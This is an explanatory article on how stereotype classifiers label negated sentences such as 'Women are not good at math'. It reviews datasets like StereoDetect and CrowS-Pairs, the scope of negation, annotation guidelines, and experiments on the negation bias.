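# Negation in stereotype classification: how classifiers label sentences such as "Women are not good at math"

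## What does a stereotype classifier do, and what can "not" change in a sentence?

A stereotype classifier is a program that labels a sentence as a stereotype about a social group, an anti-stereotype or a neutral statement. "Women are good at math" and "Women are not good at math" make opposite claims but differ by only one word, so a classifier that ignores "not" will treat them alike. The effect of "not" on the label also depends on the group. Adding it to "Women are good at math" moves the sentence towards the belief that women are weak at math, which is old and common in the United States. Adding it to "Asians are good at math", which *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) gives as an example of a stereotype, moves the sentence away from what many people believe. To label these sentences correctly, a classifier needs some information about grammar and about what a society believes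 about women and Asians.

### From a sentence to a probability

Most of the classifiers in this literature are transformers, neural networks that developers first train on large amounts of text and then fine-tune, which means training them further on sentences with known labels. Hugging Face's *Behind the pipeline*, a tutorial from a company that hosts many such models, goes through the steps using a classifier for positive and negative sentiment. A tokenizer cuts the sentence into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and maps each one to an integer. The network turns the integers into vectors and mixes them layer by layer, so that the vector for one word comes to depend on the words around it. This mixing is where "not" can alter the network's representation of "good". A small final part, the head, then outputs one raw score per label, known as a logit. The softmax function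 converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

For "I hate this so much!", the tutorial's classifier outputs logits of 4.1692 for negative and −3.3464 for positive, which softmax converts to probabilities of 0.9995 and 0.0005. Because the probabilities always add up to 1, if "not" lowers the probability of one label, the probability of at least one other label must rise. With more than two labels, it isn't obvious which one should. The 0.9995 reflects only the wide gap between the two logits. Only a test against known labels can show whether the classifier is right that often on such sentences.

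The usual measure in such tests is the F1 score, which researchers compute for each label. Precision is the share of the classifier's uses of a label that are correct, recall is the share of the sentences with that true label that it finds, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

*StereoDetect* (Shejole and Bhattacharyya, 2025) includes a test set for this task with 408 anti-stereotypes. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 300 of them as anti-stereotypes but also gives that label to 100 other sentences. Its precision is 0.75, its recall about 0.735, and its F1 about 0.74.

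Papers often report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all labels, which can hide a low score on one label. In Shejole and Bhattacharyya's results, a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT has a macro-F1 of 0.8456 but an F1 of only 0.5775 on stereotypes. The neutral and bias labels are much easier, so they raise the average. Even per-label F1 doesn't measure how well a classifier handles negation. If a test set contains few negated sentences, a classifier can get them all wrong and its score will barely drop.

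### What the labels mean

Shejole and Bhattacharyya represent a stereotype or an anti-stereotype as a five-tuple, $(T, R, A, C, I)$. $T$ is the target group and $A$ the attribute, meaning the trait, behaviour or role that the sentence gives to the group. $R$ is the relation that links the two, usually a verb. $C$ is the community whose beliefs count, and $I$ is the time interval. "Hispanics love to dance" becomes:

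(Hispanics, love to, dance, U.S. context, 2020–21)

A stereotype is then an overgeneralization about $T$ that is widely held in $C$ during $I$. An anti-stereotype is an overgeneralization that goes against what $C$ expects of $T$; one of their examples is "Football players are weak". It doesn't have to be the exact opposite of a stereotype. They suggest that if a group is expected to be poor, the anti-stereotype might be that its members are wise.

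Only the first three parts of the tuple appear in the sentence. The other two come from outside it and can decide the label. Shejole and Bhattacharyya point out that Americans stereotyped Jews as religious and uneducated at the start of the twentieth century and as high achievers at the start of the twenty-first, so the same sentence about Jewish achievement could get a different label in each period.

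The word "not" can change the relation or the attribute, but it can't change the community or the date. In the paper's tuples, it tends to be part of the attribute, as in the anti-stereotype (Bengalis, are, not artistic at all). That "not" doesn't negate the stereotype listed beside it, which is that Bengalis eat rice and fish every day. On the same pattern, "Women are not good at math" has the target group "women", the relation "are" and the attribute "not good at math".

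A neutral statement makes no overgeneralization about a group, but it can be false. Shejole and Bhattacharyya's annotation guidelines include a sentence that places the Crimean Tatars in the Congo Basin. The sentence is false but still neutral, because it makes no claim about what Crimean Tatars are like.

Their remaining label, bias, is mainly for opinionated statements about individuals, such as "The psychologist sits in a big chair and he does not show any emotion." This sentence also contains "not", but its claim is about one man. The label can also apply to statements about groups. Their instructions for language models allow bias to target "individuals or groups", and the dataset labels "People from her area like to eat goat meat" as bias.

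### Five datasets and their labels

A classifier can only learn the distinctions in its training labels, and these distinctions differ across the main datasets in this field. The two oldest datasets were never meant for training classifiers. StereoSet has 16,995 items across gender, profession, race and religion, each with a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated option. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft", "determined" and "fish". Nadeem and colleagues built it to measure how often a language model prefers the stereotyped option, and deliberately left out a training set. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) still describes StereoSet as foundational.

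Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) had a similar aim in *CrowS-Pairs* and also collected only test data. Their 1,508 sentence pairs cover nine types of bias, and the two sentences in a pair differ only in the words that identify the group. For example, one sentence states that people in trailer parks are alcoholics, and the other states the same about people in mansions. One sentence in each pair is more stereotyping than the other. About 15% of the pairs start from a sentence that violates a stereotype.

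In *Towards Auditing Large Language Models*, Wu, Bulathwela and Koshiyama (2023) turned both collections into training data. Their Multi-Grain Stereotype Dataset (MGSD) has 52,751 texts by their count (later papers give 51,867), each labelled stereotype, anti-stereotype or unrelated. They built it to train a classifier that could score any text a language model produces, which a fixed list of test items can't do.

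*HEARTS* (King, Wu and colleagues, 2024) expanded this dataset into EMGSD, which has 57,201 texts, by adding material on LGBTQ+ people and nationalities, again to train a classifier for language model output. EMGSD labels texts as stereotype, neutral or unrelated, with no label for anti-stereotypes. It labels "Most bartenders are disconnected to their customers" as neutral, but Shejole and Bhattacharyya regard the sentence as a mislabelled anti-stereotype. A classifier trained on EMGSD can learn that "not" takes a sentence out of the stereotype class, but it can't learn from these labels to distinguish a claim that defies expectations from a plain fact about the group.

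StereoDetect is much smaller, with 9,112 sentences, and is designed to detect stereotypes and anti-stereotypes themselves. It has five labels: stereotype, anti-stereotype, bias, neutral with a target group and neutral without one. Shejole and Bhattacharyya took many of its sentences from StereoSet and rewrote them as claims about whole groups. They assumed the community was the United States and the time was 2020–21. The gender groups they list for stereotypes and anti-stereotypes include mothers, sisters and schoolgirls, but not women in general.

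### Kinds and scope of negation

Negation is common, and "not" is only one of its forms. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) cites counts in which over 28% of sentences from English books and about 9% of those in Wikipedia contain negation. It lists 214 negating words and phrases, 167 of which negate with a prefix or suffix, as in "careless". *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) also includes words that are negative in themselves, such as "deny" and "lack", and pairs of opposites.

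For sentences about social groups, four kinds matter most. They differ in scope, the part of the sentence that the negation applies to.

| Kind | Example | What the negation applies to | What the speaker is committed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated predicate | Women are not good at math | "good at math" | Women in general lack the trait |
| Negated quantifier | Not all women are good at math | "all women are good at math" | At least one woman lacks the trait |
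| Prefix or opposite word | Women are unkind; women are bad at math | The trait itself, within a single word | Women in general have the opposite trait |
| Denial of a quoted claim | It is not true that women are bad at math | The whole claim | The claim is wrong |

The difference between the first two rows is easiest to see in logical notation. Let $V$ mean "violent", and treat the generalization as a claim about every member of the group $G$. Negating the predicate gives $\forall x\,(G(x) \rightarrow \neg V(x))$, which means that no member is violent. Negating the quantifier gives $\neg\forall x\,(G(x) \rightarrow V(x))$, which a single peaceful member makes true even if everyone else is violent. Everyday generalizations are looser, since a few counterexamples don't refute "women are good at math", but negating the predicate still makes the stronger claim. English word order doesn't always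 show the scope of "not". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) gives the example "All the boys didn't leave", which can mean that every boy stayed or only that some did.

Negating a word is also different from replacing it with its opposite. The encyclopedia calls "Socrates is wise" and "Socrates isn't wise" contradictories, meaning that exactly one of them is true. "Socrates is wise" and "Socrates is unwise" are contraries, which can't both be true but can both be false, because Socrates might be somewhere in between. By the same logic, "not good at math" is a weaker claim than "bad at math" because it also covers people who are average.

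Horn, in *A Natural History of Negation*, describes how people tend to strengthen "I don't like it" into "I dislike it", and many listeners will presumably hear "not good at math" as "bad at math" in the same way. But "bad" contains no negating word, so a search for "not" and negative prefixes would miss it. Petcu and colleagues note that the opposition between antonyms shows only when one compares two sentences.

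The last row concerns a claim that someone has already made or might make. According to the encyclopedia, a negative sentence typically rejects an idea already under consideration, while an affirmative sentence usually introduces one. Rejecting the claim that women are bad at math is not the same as asserting that women as a group are good at it.

Sometimes "not" rejects only the wording. In Horn's example, "I don't like it – I *love* it", the speaker objects to "like" as too weak. "Women aren't good at math, they're brilliant at it" works the same way, and its first clause alone would mean the opposite of the whole sentence. The right label for each of these kinds of negation depends on the society as well as the grammar.

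### What a wrong label costs

One major use of stereotype classifiers is auditing language models. King and colleagues collected 1,050 short responses from each of 12 language models and reported the share that their classifier labelled as stereotypical. Among the newest models from each provider, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B had the highest share, 50.7%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4o at 42.5%, a difference of about 86 responses. Errors spread evenly across models would have little effect on the ranking. But if the classifier mistook denials such as "not all women are bad at math" for stereotypes, a model that gave more denials would look worse than it is.

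A single mistake can affect Wu and colleagues' audit more, because they score each passage by its highest-scoring sentence and then average over passages. If a model writes nineteen harmless sentences and one that denies a stereotype, and the classifier gives the denial a stereotype probability of 0.9, the whole passage scores 0.9.

Developers also use classifiers to clean training text. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, built a pipeline that filters out stereotyped sentences, partly because the European Union's AI Act requires developers to look for bias in their data. They group content moderation tools such as Llama Guard and Perspective API with other classifier-based methods. If a filter wrongly flags a denial, it deletes a sentence that argues against the stereotype, and if it misses a "not", it can leave a stereotype in the training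 data. A moderator who relies on such labels could also take down a user's objection to a stereotype.

A classifier's errors matter less when a person checks its output. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) describes *Persona-L*, a tool for writing fictional user profiles. The tool highlights sentences that its detector flags and shows a confidence score beside each. It leaves the text unchanged, so a false alarm takes only a moment of the user's attention, but a stereotype the detector misses is not highlighted.

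## Which label should "Women are not good at math" get?

In the United States, "Women are not good at math" should get the label "stereotype". It makes a general claim about women, and the claim matches a belief that Americans have known about for decades. Shejole and Bhattacharyya instead describe it as a negated stereotype and treat "anti-stereotype" as the correct label, which would make sense only if the stereotype were that women are good at math.

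### A rule in two steps

The definitions in *StereoDetect* lead to a simple procedure. The first step is to work out what the sentence claims about the group once "not" has had its effect. The second is to compare that claim with what the community expects of the group at the time. Let $A'$ be the attribute after negation, and let $E(T, C, I)$ be the set of attributes that community $C$ expects of target group $T$ during period $I$. Leaving aside the bias label, the rule is:

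$$
\text{label} =
\begin{cases}
\text{neutral} & \text{if the sentence does not generalize about } T\\
\text{stereotype} & \text{if it does, and } A' \text{ is in } E(T, C, I)\\
\text{anti-stereotype} & \text{if it does, and } A' \text{ goes against } E(T, C, I)
\end{cases}
$$

The word "not" can change $A'$ or stop a sentence from being a generalization, but it doesn't affect $E$. Shejole and Bhattacharyya use nearly the same order in one of their prompts for language models. The model first checks whether the sentence mentions a social group, then whether it generalizes or concerns a single person, and only then whether the generalization is common in American society.

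| Sentence | What it claims | Stereotype in the United States | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women are good at math | Women in general have the ability | Women are weak at math | Anti-stereotype |
| Women are not good at math | Women in general lack the ability | Women are weak at math | Stereotype |
| Asians are good at math | Asians in general have the ability | Asians are strong at math | Stereotype |
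| Asians are not good at math | Asians in general lack the ability | Asians are strong at math | Anti-stereotype |
| Muslims are violent | Muslims in general have the trait | Muslims are violent | Stereotype |
| Muslims are not violent | Muslims in general lack the trait | Muslims are violent | Anti-stereotype (disputed) |
| Not all Muslims are violent | At least one Muslim lacks the trait | Muslims are violent | Neutral (disputed) |

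The labels for "Asians are good at math", "Muslims are violent" and "Not all Muslims are violent" come directly from Shejole and Bhattacharyya. The others follow from the rule.

Adding "not" turns an anti-stereotype into a stereotype in the sentences about women and does the reverse in the sentences about Asians. It can also turn a stereotype about women into an anti-stereotype, as in "Women are not bad at math." Negating a factual sentence may not change its label. To get false but neutral sentences for their dataset, Shejole and Bhattacharyya had the language model GPT-4o negate or alter facts from Wikipedia, and kept only the results that all three annotators labeled neutral. "Afghans do not come from Afghanistan" would be one such sentence.

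The label also doesn't depend on whether the sentence is flattering. "Asians are good at math" is a stereotype even though it is a compliment, and the dataset labels the insult "Researchers are careless" as an anti-stereotype. A classifier that treated every unflattering claim about a group as a stereotype would label "Women are not good at math" correctly but mislabel "Researchers are careless."

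The rule doesn't cover generalizations about which a community has no expectation. With "Bartenders are not good at chess", for example, it's hard to say which belief the sentence repeats or contradicts. The prompt reserves "anti-stereotype" for generalizations that contradict a common stereotype, so it offers no obvious label here. The dataset uses the term more loosely. It labels "Japanese like tacos" as an anti-stereotype, although there is no common stereotype that Japanese people dislike tacos.

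*Reinforcement Guided Multi-Task Learning Framework for Low-Resource Stereotype Detection* (Pujari, Oveson and colleagues, 2022) defines an anti-stereotype as any over-simplified belief about a group, as long as the belief isn't widely known. Under this definition, the sentence about bartenders gets a label, but the category mixes claims that challenge a stereotype with claims that hardly anyone has considered. "Women are not good at math" gets the same label under either definition if the belief behind it is well known.

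### Is the belief about women and math a stereotype?

Much of the evidence comes from research on stereotype threat, the discomfort people feel when they risk confirming a negative stereotype about their group. Spencer, Steele and Quinn proposed it in 1999 as an explanation for the gap between men and women in mathematics. This explanation requires that women know about the stereotype, because a woman can't worry about confirming a belief she has never heard of. *Learning in a Man's World* (Steele et al., 2002) states that women are "well aware" that stereotypes depict them as bad at math and science. It cites work from 1984, so the belief was familiar long before the period that StereoDetect covers.

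It is much less certain that stereotype threat lowers women's scores. Stoet and Geary (2012), in *Can Stereotype Threat Explain the Gender Gap in Mathematics Performance and Achievement?*, reviewed the attempts to repeat the 1999 result. Only 55% of the articles whose experiments could have reproduced it did so, and half of those had statistically adjusted for earlier math scores, which Stoet and Geary regard as a confound. Among the experiments without this confound, only 30% reproduced the result. These failures count against the claim that the stereotype harms test performance, but they don't show that the stereotype is unknown, since women could be aware of it and still do equally well.

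Stoet and Geary also report that men and women score similarly in most areas of mathematics, with a consistent gap in men's favour only among the highest scorers. A sentence reporting this gap would be neutral under StereoDetect's guidelines, which allow factual claims about a group if they are based on studies or reputable reports. "Women are not good at math" goes well beyond that finding because it presents a difference among the highest scorers as a trait of women in general.

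The definitions differ on whether a stereotype must be widely known or widely held. Pujari and colleagues ask whether a belief is widely known, and the evidence on women's awareness fits that test well. Shejole and Bhattacharyya require a belief that most of society endorses. Awareness alone can't establish that, because a person can know a stereotype and reject it. A direct test would be a survey asking a representative sample of Americans in 2020–21 whether they themselves thought women were worse at math.

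"Anti-stereotype" would be the wrong label even if a survey found that few Americans believed the sentence. If most Americans thought men and women were equally able at math, "Women are not good at math" would just be an unpopular generalization. To be an anti-stereotype under Shejole and Bhattacharyya's definition, it would need Americans to expect women to be good at math, as they expect Asians to be. Under Pujari and colleagues' definition, the belief would have to become obscure, and a belief can stay well known long after most people have given it up.

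This is why the community and the date belong in the definition. In a country where people expected women to be good at math, "Women are not good at math" would be an anti-stereotype. Shejole and Bhattacharyya cite *SeeGULL*, a dataset of 7,750 stereotypes about 179 groups, as evidence that beliefs about the same group vary substantially from region to region. They also cite studies in which Arab women found a medium amount of body fat most acceptable, while American women tended to prefer slender bodies. These studies are weaker evidence because they concern what women find acceptable rather than what a society believes women are like.

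A classifier usually receives only the text, without the country or the year, so whoever builds the dataset has to specify both in advance. Shejole and Bhattacharyya propose a framework in which the system identifies the target group, looks for background knowledge about it in the training data or an outside source, and declines to give a label if it finds none. StereoDetect's target groups don't include women in general, so a strict version of this system might need to look up American beliefs about women before labelling the sentence about math.

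### "Not violent" and "not all violent"

"Muslims are peaceful" is easy to label, since it gives the group a trait that contradicts the stereotype, and StereoDetect lists it as an anti-stereotype. "Muslims are not violent" is among the hardest cases in the table because it might be a weaker version of the same claim, or it might only reject what someone else has said.

The ambiguity comes from the looseness of everyday generalizations. Let $\text{Gen}$ stand for "in general", $M$ for "is a Muslim" and $V$ for "is violent". The sentence then has two possible readings:

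$$\text{Gen}\,x\,(M(x) \rightarrow \neg V(x)) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \neg\,\text{Gen}\,x\,(M(x) \rightarrow V(x))$$

"Muslims are not violent" can mean that Muslims in general are non-violent, or only that it is false that Muslims in general are violent. The second reading rejects a generalization without putting another in its place. Similarly, if half the members of a chess club are tall, it's false that the members are tall in general, but it's also false that they are short in general. The first reading is a generalization that defies the stereotype, so it is an anti-stereotype. The second is a denial, so it is neutral under the two-step rule.

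For a sentence on its own, the left-hand reading seems the better default. The subject is the whole group, and "not violent" describes it just as "violent" would. This reading also fits StereoDetect, where Shejole and Bhattacharyya allow an anti-stereotype to differ from a stereotype by negation as well as by substitution, as in "Bengalis are not artistic". Context can favour the other reading. If someone writes "Muslims are violent" and another person replies "No, Muslims are not violent, some people are", the second person is rejecting the link between the religion and the trait.

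"Women are not good at math" is ambiguous in the same way. Someone could say it to reject the generalization that women have a special gift for numbers, and might add "and neither are men, it depends on the person", which would make the sentence a denial. Without that addition, a reader has little reason to read it as a denial, particularly when the usual reading repeats a familiar belief.

"Not all Muslims are violent" is less ambiguous. It literally means only that at least one Muslim is not violent. That is not an overgeneralization, so Shejole and Bhattacharyya give "neutral" as the ideal label. Two older classifiers in their comparison labeled the sentence a stereotype.

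There are two reasonable objections to labeling "Not all Muslims are violent" as "neutral". First, the sentence can imply that some or even many Muslims are violent, just as "Not all the guests have left" usually implies that some have. A speaker could use it to concede an exception while keeping the general belief. Second, people usually say it to take a side in an argument rather than to state a fact, and StereoDetect's guidelines classify opinionated statements as bias. These objections make "neutral" fit less well than it does for a sentence about where Afghans live, but neither makes the sentence an anti-stereotype.

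If a dataset gives "Muslims are not violent" and "Not all Muslims are violent" the same label, a classifier can't learn from it that they make different claims. To label them differently, annotators need a rule about the scope of the negation, and two annotators who read the same sentence differently may both be following that rule correctly.

### What counts as the opposite of a stereotype?

The older benchmarks were unclear on this point. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined four datasets of paired sentences: StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, *WinoBias* and *Winogender*. The last two test whether a program links "he" or "she" to an occupation according to gender stereotypes. Four of the researchers read examples from each dataset, drew up a list of faults, and used it to label a sample of 100 tests per dataset (for Winogender, all 120 sentence templates).

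One fault that Blodgett and colleagues list is confusing anti-stereotypes with sentences that are merely not stereotypes. They found that the sentence paired with a stereotype could subvert it, negate it, state a fact, or be irrelevant. In one CrowS-Pairs example, the statement that Black people will steal anything is paired with the statement that they "won't steal anything". Blodgett and colleagues class this as negation, but they class replacing "evil" with "peaceful" in a sentence about Islam as subversion.

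Their distinction doesn't fully match the two-step rule. "Black people won't steal anything" contains a negation, but it also makes the sweeping claim that members of the group never steal. The rule would label it an anti-stereotype, just as it would "Black people are honest". A sentence is a mere denial if it negates a stereotype without making a new generalization, and a sentence with "not" in it can still make one.

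Blodgett and colleagues were concerned with using sentence pairs to score language models. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs treat an even split in a model's preferences as ideal, which makes sense only if the two sentences in a pair ought to be equally probable. If the sentence paired with the stereotype is simply true, a good model should arguably prefer it, and a score away from 50% would not be evidence of prejudice. For a classifier, the problem is in the training labels. The MGSD dataset took its anti-stereotypes from these two collections, so its single anti-stereotype label covers sentences that oppose a stereotype in several different ways.

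The share of pairs without any of the listed faults was small in most of the datasets:

| Dataset | No listed fault | No fault beyond basic errors of language and consistency |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, choice of word within a sentence | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, choice of following sentence | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, grammar decides the pronoun | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, world knowledge decides the pronoun | 22% | 28% |
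| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

These figures from Blodgett and colleagues cover every fault on the list, including misspellings and mismatched groups, so we can't tell from them how many pairs had unclear negation. They are also rough, because they come from samples of about 100. In the second column, which ignores basic errors, over 90% of the sampled CrowS-Pairs tests still had a more serious fault, so careless spelling was not the main problem.

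Before building StereoDetect, Shejole and Bhattacharyya removed StereoSet sentences with the faults that Blodgett and colleagues had identified. But they didn't separate negation from subversion, and accepted both as ways to form an anti-stereotype. This is defensible as long as the negated sentence still generalizes about the group.

### How annotation guidelines treat denials

Few annotation guidelines address negated stereotypes directly. StereoDetect comes closest, in its data about LGBTQ+ people. Shejole and Bhattacharyya took 272 stereotypes from an existing collection and asked GPT-4o to write their opposites. Three annotators then checked whether each new sentence was opposite in meaning to the stereotype and also overgeneralized about the group, and a sentence stayed in the dataset if at least two agreed. "LGBTQ+ people are not confused" could pass this test, while "Not all LGBTQ+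 people are confused" should fail because it doesn't generalize. GPT-4o probably wrote few sentences like these, since the prompt asked for a complete reversal of tone and gave an example describing LGBTQ+ people as resilient and confident.

Pujari and colleagues split the judgment into separate questions for annotators in the United States. One was whether the text intentionally expresses an over-simplified belief about a type of person, another was whether it unintentionally contains a widely known stereotypical association, and a third was whether it sounds made up. Three people answered for each text, and the majority decided. None of the questions mentions negation. Taken literally, "Not all Muslims are violent" expresses no over-simplified belief, but an annotator could reasonably answer yes to the question about unintended associations because the sentence links Muslims and violence.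 Annotators could therefore label a denial as an implicit stereotype.

Schmeisser-Nieto, Nofre and Taulé (2022) adopt that result as a rule in a Spanish guideline, *Criteria for the Annotation of Implicit Stereotypes*. They studied reader comments on news about immigration and listed 13 signs that a comment conveys a stereotype indirectly. One sign covers euphemism, reported speech and the denial of a statement that contains a stereotype. Their example of a denial is "No hay personas ilegales" ("There are no illegal persons"). Their example of reported speech is a comment that rebukes another reader for suggesting that immigrants are uncivilised. Both speakers oppose the stereotype, but under the guideline their words count as conveying it.

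StereoDetect's labels depend on what a sentence claims, whereas the Spanish criteria cover any stereotype that a reader can infer from it. Someone studying how stereotypes circulate might want to find denials too, especially if a denial can remind readers of the belief it rejects. The Spanish label would be a poor guide for a moderator deciding which comments to remove, because it puts comments that object to a stereotype in the same class as comments that spread it.

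The rule also had very little testing. Four annotators applied the 13 criteria to 426 sentences that contained stereotypes. They never unanimously found the sign that includes denial, and they reached partial agreement on only six sentences. Pairs of annotators still agreed 92.6% of the time on average, but mostly that the sign was absent. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.075, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Schmeisser-Nieto and colleagues note that kappa can be misleadingly low when a category is rare. Even so, six partial agreements are too few to show that annotators can apply the rule consistently.

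In the later *Stereohoax*, Schmeisser-Nieto, Cignarella and colleagues (2024) collected 17,814 French, Italian and Spanish tweets from conversations about false news stories that blamed immigrants for crimes or other threats. Their guidelines define a stereotype as a positive or negative feature that the speaker applies to the whole group, regardless of whether society expects that feature. "Immigrants are honest" could therefore count as a positive stereotype, although under StereoDetect's definition it would be an anti-stereotype in a society that thinks of immigrants as criminals. "Immigrants are not criminals" is harder to label, because it's unclear whether the absence of a bad trait counts as a positive feature.

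Annotators of an earlier release of the same collection seem to have left many objections out of the stereotype class. In *A Multilingual Dataset of Racial Stereotypes in Social Media Conversational Threads*, Bourgeade, Cignarella and colleagues (2023) report that every French tweet that opened a conversation contained a stereotype, but only 14% of the direct replies did. They attribute the drop largely to replies that criticised the false story, and words such as "fake" and "ridiculous" were typical of the French tweets without stereotypes. But a reply can call a story fake without mentioning any trait of immigrants, so these figures don't show how the annotators treated a direct denial such as "immigrants are not criminals".

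Annotators agreed well on whether a tweet contained a stereotype in Spanish (kappa 0.76) and French (0.73), but less well in Italian (0.48). Bourgeade and colleagues suspect that Italian conversations drifted off topic more often, leaving annotators unsure. That explanation does not involve negation, and separate agreement figures for denials would be needed to tell whether they also caused disagreement.

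The two-step rule is hardest to apply to the Spanish parliamentary speeches in *How Do You Speak about Immigrants?* (2021). Its annotators labelled narratives that implicitly convey a stereotyped view of immigrants, rather than the attributes that speakers give them. The categories include immigrants as victims, as an economic resource and as a threat. A politician who said that immigrants are not criminals but victims would reject the threat narrative but adopt the victim narrative, so the speech could still count as stereotyped. A developer who merged this dataset with StereoDetect could train a classifier on conflicting labels for the same kind of denial.

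## Does denying a stereotype also pass it on?

The Spanish guideline that counts a denial as conveying a stereotype makes sense only if readers can pick up a belief from a sentence that rejects it. Experiments suggest that they sometimes can. The evidence is strongest for comparisons such as "girls are as good as boys at math" and weaker for the word "not", partly because the experiments on "not" used descriptions of individuals rather than groups.

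Linguists separate what a sentence asserts from what it presupposes, or takes for granted. "Women are no longer bad at math" asserts that women aren't bad at math now and presupposes that they used to be. "Not" has a similar but weaker effect, because it suggests what someone expected, though the listener may not infer it. *The Negation Bias in Stereotype Maintenance* (Beukeboom, Burgers and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "the train was not late this morning", which people are more likely to say about a train that is usually late. The speaker could add "and it never is" without contradiction, whereas "women are no longer bad at math, and they never were" makes little sense.

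### What "not stupid" tells a listener

In *The Negation Bias*, Beukeboom, Finkenauer and Wigboldus (2010) tested whether stereotypes affect the choice between negating a word and using its opposite. In one experiment, participants picked the more natural of two sentences, such as "The rock musician did not leave a messy hotel room" and "The rock musician left a neat hotel room". They were more likely to pick the negated version when the behaviour defied a stereotype, as with a tidy rock musician, than when it was expected, as with a tidy cleaner.

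In another experiment, participants read, for example, that a professor or a garbage man had scored low on an IQ test, and rated on a seven-point scale how appropriate it was to call him "not smart". They found the phrase more appropriate for the professor. When participants wrote their own descriptions, they also used more negations for a man who did jazz ballet or a woman who played rugby than for a man who played rugby or a woman who did jazz ballet. Beukeboom, Finkenauer and Wigboldus call this tendency the negation bias.

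In a fourth experiment, when a description contained a negation, listeners inferred that the behaviour was an exception and that it owed more to the situation than to the person's character. For example, a listener who hears that the garbage man with a high score is "not stupid" might put the score down to an easy test. This result bears most directly on whether denying a stereotype passes it on, but the 2019 replication didn't repeat the experiment. It tested only which descriptions people find appropriate.

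For that replication, Beukeboom and colleagues recruited 693 native speakers of five languages, in much larger samples than the original. Each participant rated descriptions of 24 behaviours, such as a student or a housewife washing the dishes straight after dinner. In all five languages, people found negations more appropriate when the behaviour defied a stereotype, but the difference was often tiny:

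| Language | Participants | "Not" for expected behaviour | "Not" for unexpected behaviour | Effect size (partial eta squared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian | 115 | 3.94 | 4.37 | 0.31 |
| Serbian | 122 | 4.15 | 4.53 | 0.19 |
| English | 111 | 4.86 | 4.98 | 0.05 |
| Finnish | 111 | 4.47 | 4.61 | 0.03 |
| Dutch | 234 | 4.58 | 4.71 | 0.02 |

In the original experiment, the stereotype's effect on the gap between negated and affirmative descriptions had a partial eta squared of 0.46. This is the share of the variation that an effect explains once the other effects are set aside. Even for unexpected behaviour, people in every language still rated the affirmative word higher on average (5.34 against 4.98 in English). English speakers find "not messy" almost as suitable when they aren't surprised, so it is weak evidence of what they expected.

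The English result also came on the third attempt, after two earlier runs, one British and one American, failed to confirm the prediction. Beukeboom and colleagues blame a mistranslation that asked whether descriptions were "applicable" rather than "appropriate". That may be right, but the abstract of the 2010 paper describes participants as judging "applicability", so it isn't obvious that the word would confuse anyone.

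Evidence about these individuals may not apply to the sentences that a stereotype classifier labels. "He is not stupid" can mark one garbage man as an exception to a rule about garbage men, but "Muslims are not violent" is about Muslims in general, so it can't mark an exception in that way. It could still suggest that somebody expects Muslims to be violent.

The negation in "Women are not good at math", if it suggests any expectation, suggests that women would be good at math, which is the opposite of the stereotype. The negation bias implies that someone who holds the stereotype should slightly prefer "bad at math". This sentence spreads the stereotype by asserting it, whereas "Muslims are not violent" could spread one only by bringing it to mind.

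Such an effect may occur because readers process the negated word before they apply the "not". According to Fraenkel and Schul (2008), someone reading "the coffee is not hot" first activates ideas associated with "hot" and then combines them with "not". Beukeboom and colleagues suggest that a prefix may avoid this, because people tend to understand a word like "unhappy" in a single step. If so, "Muslims are peaceful" would be a safer way to contradict the stereotype than "Muslims are not violent". But the 2019 results don't settle why the negation bias occurs. How unexpected people found a behaviour predicted their ratings of negations in Hungarian and Serbian, but not in English, Dutch or Finnish.

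### "Girls are as good as boys at math"

A sentence can deny a difference between groups without containing "not". Chestnut and Markman (2018), in *Girls Are as Good as Boys at Math*, argue that such a sentence can still imply a difference through the order in which it names the groups. "Zebras are like horses" sounds better than "Horses are like zebras" because people put the more typical item last and use it as the reference point. In "girls are as good as boys at math", boys are the reference point, so a reader may infer that boys are naturally more talented.

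Chestnut and Markman tested this on 640 American adults, with 128 in each of five groups. Four groups read a short summary of a real study that found no gender difference in math scores. The summaries differed only in how three sentences expressed the equality. Participants then said which gender was naturally more skilled at math, or which had to work harder to be good at it. The fifth group answered without reading anything. A second experiment, with another 640 adults, did the same for verbal ability, where the stereotype favours girls.

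| Wording of the summary | Math: favoured boys | Verbal ability: favoured girls |
|---|---|---|
| No summary | 67% | 80% |
| Girls do as well as boys | 71% | 62% |
| Boys do as well as girls | 32% | 86% |
| Girls and boys do equally well | 52% | 63% |
| Boys and girls do equally well | 53% | 70% |

"Favoured" means that a participant judged that gender to have more natural ability or to need less effort. Participants had to choose one gender, so a group with no bias would split evenly.

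Swapping "girls" and "boys" accounts for all of the large gap between 71% and 32% in the math column. The rise from 67% in the group that read nothing to 71% is well within chance, so "girls do as well as boys" failed to weaken the stereotype, but there's no good evidence that it strengthened it. Some participants may also have been reporting what they thought the writer believed, a possibility Chestnut and Markman raise themselves.

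Later work shows that many readers resist the implication. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, gave the math summary to 597 adults and asked which part had most influenced their answer. Among the 29% who didn't cite the sentences about equality, 77% favoured boys after reading "girls do as well as boys", against 35% after the reverse wording. Among those who did cite them, the figures were 51% and 29%. The 22-point gap in this second group suggests that the effect also occurs in people who are explicitly aware of it, although the title of an earlier paper by Doherty, Flusberg and Holmes limits it to people who are not.

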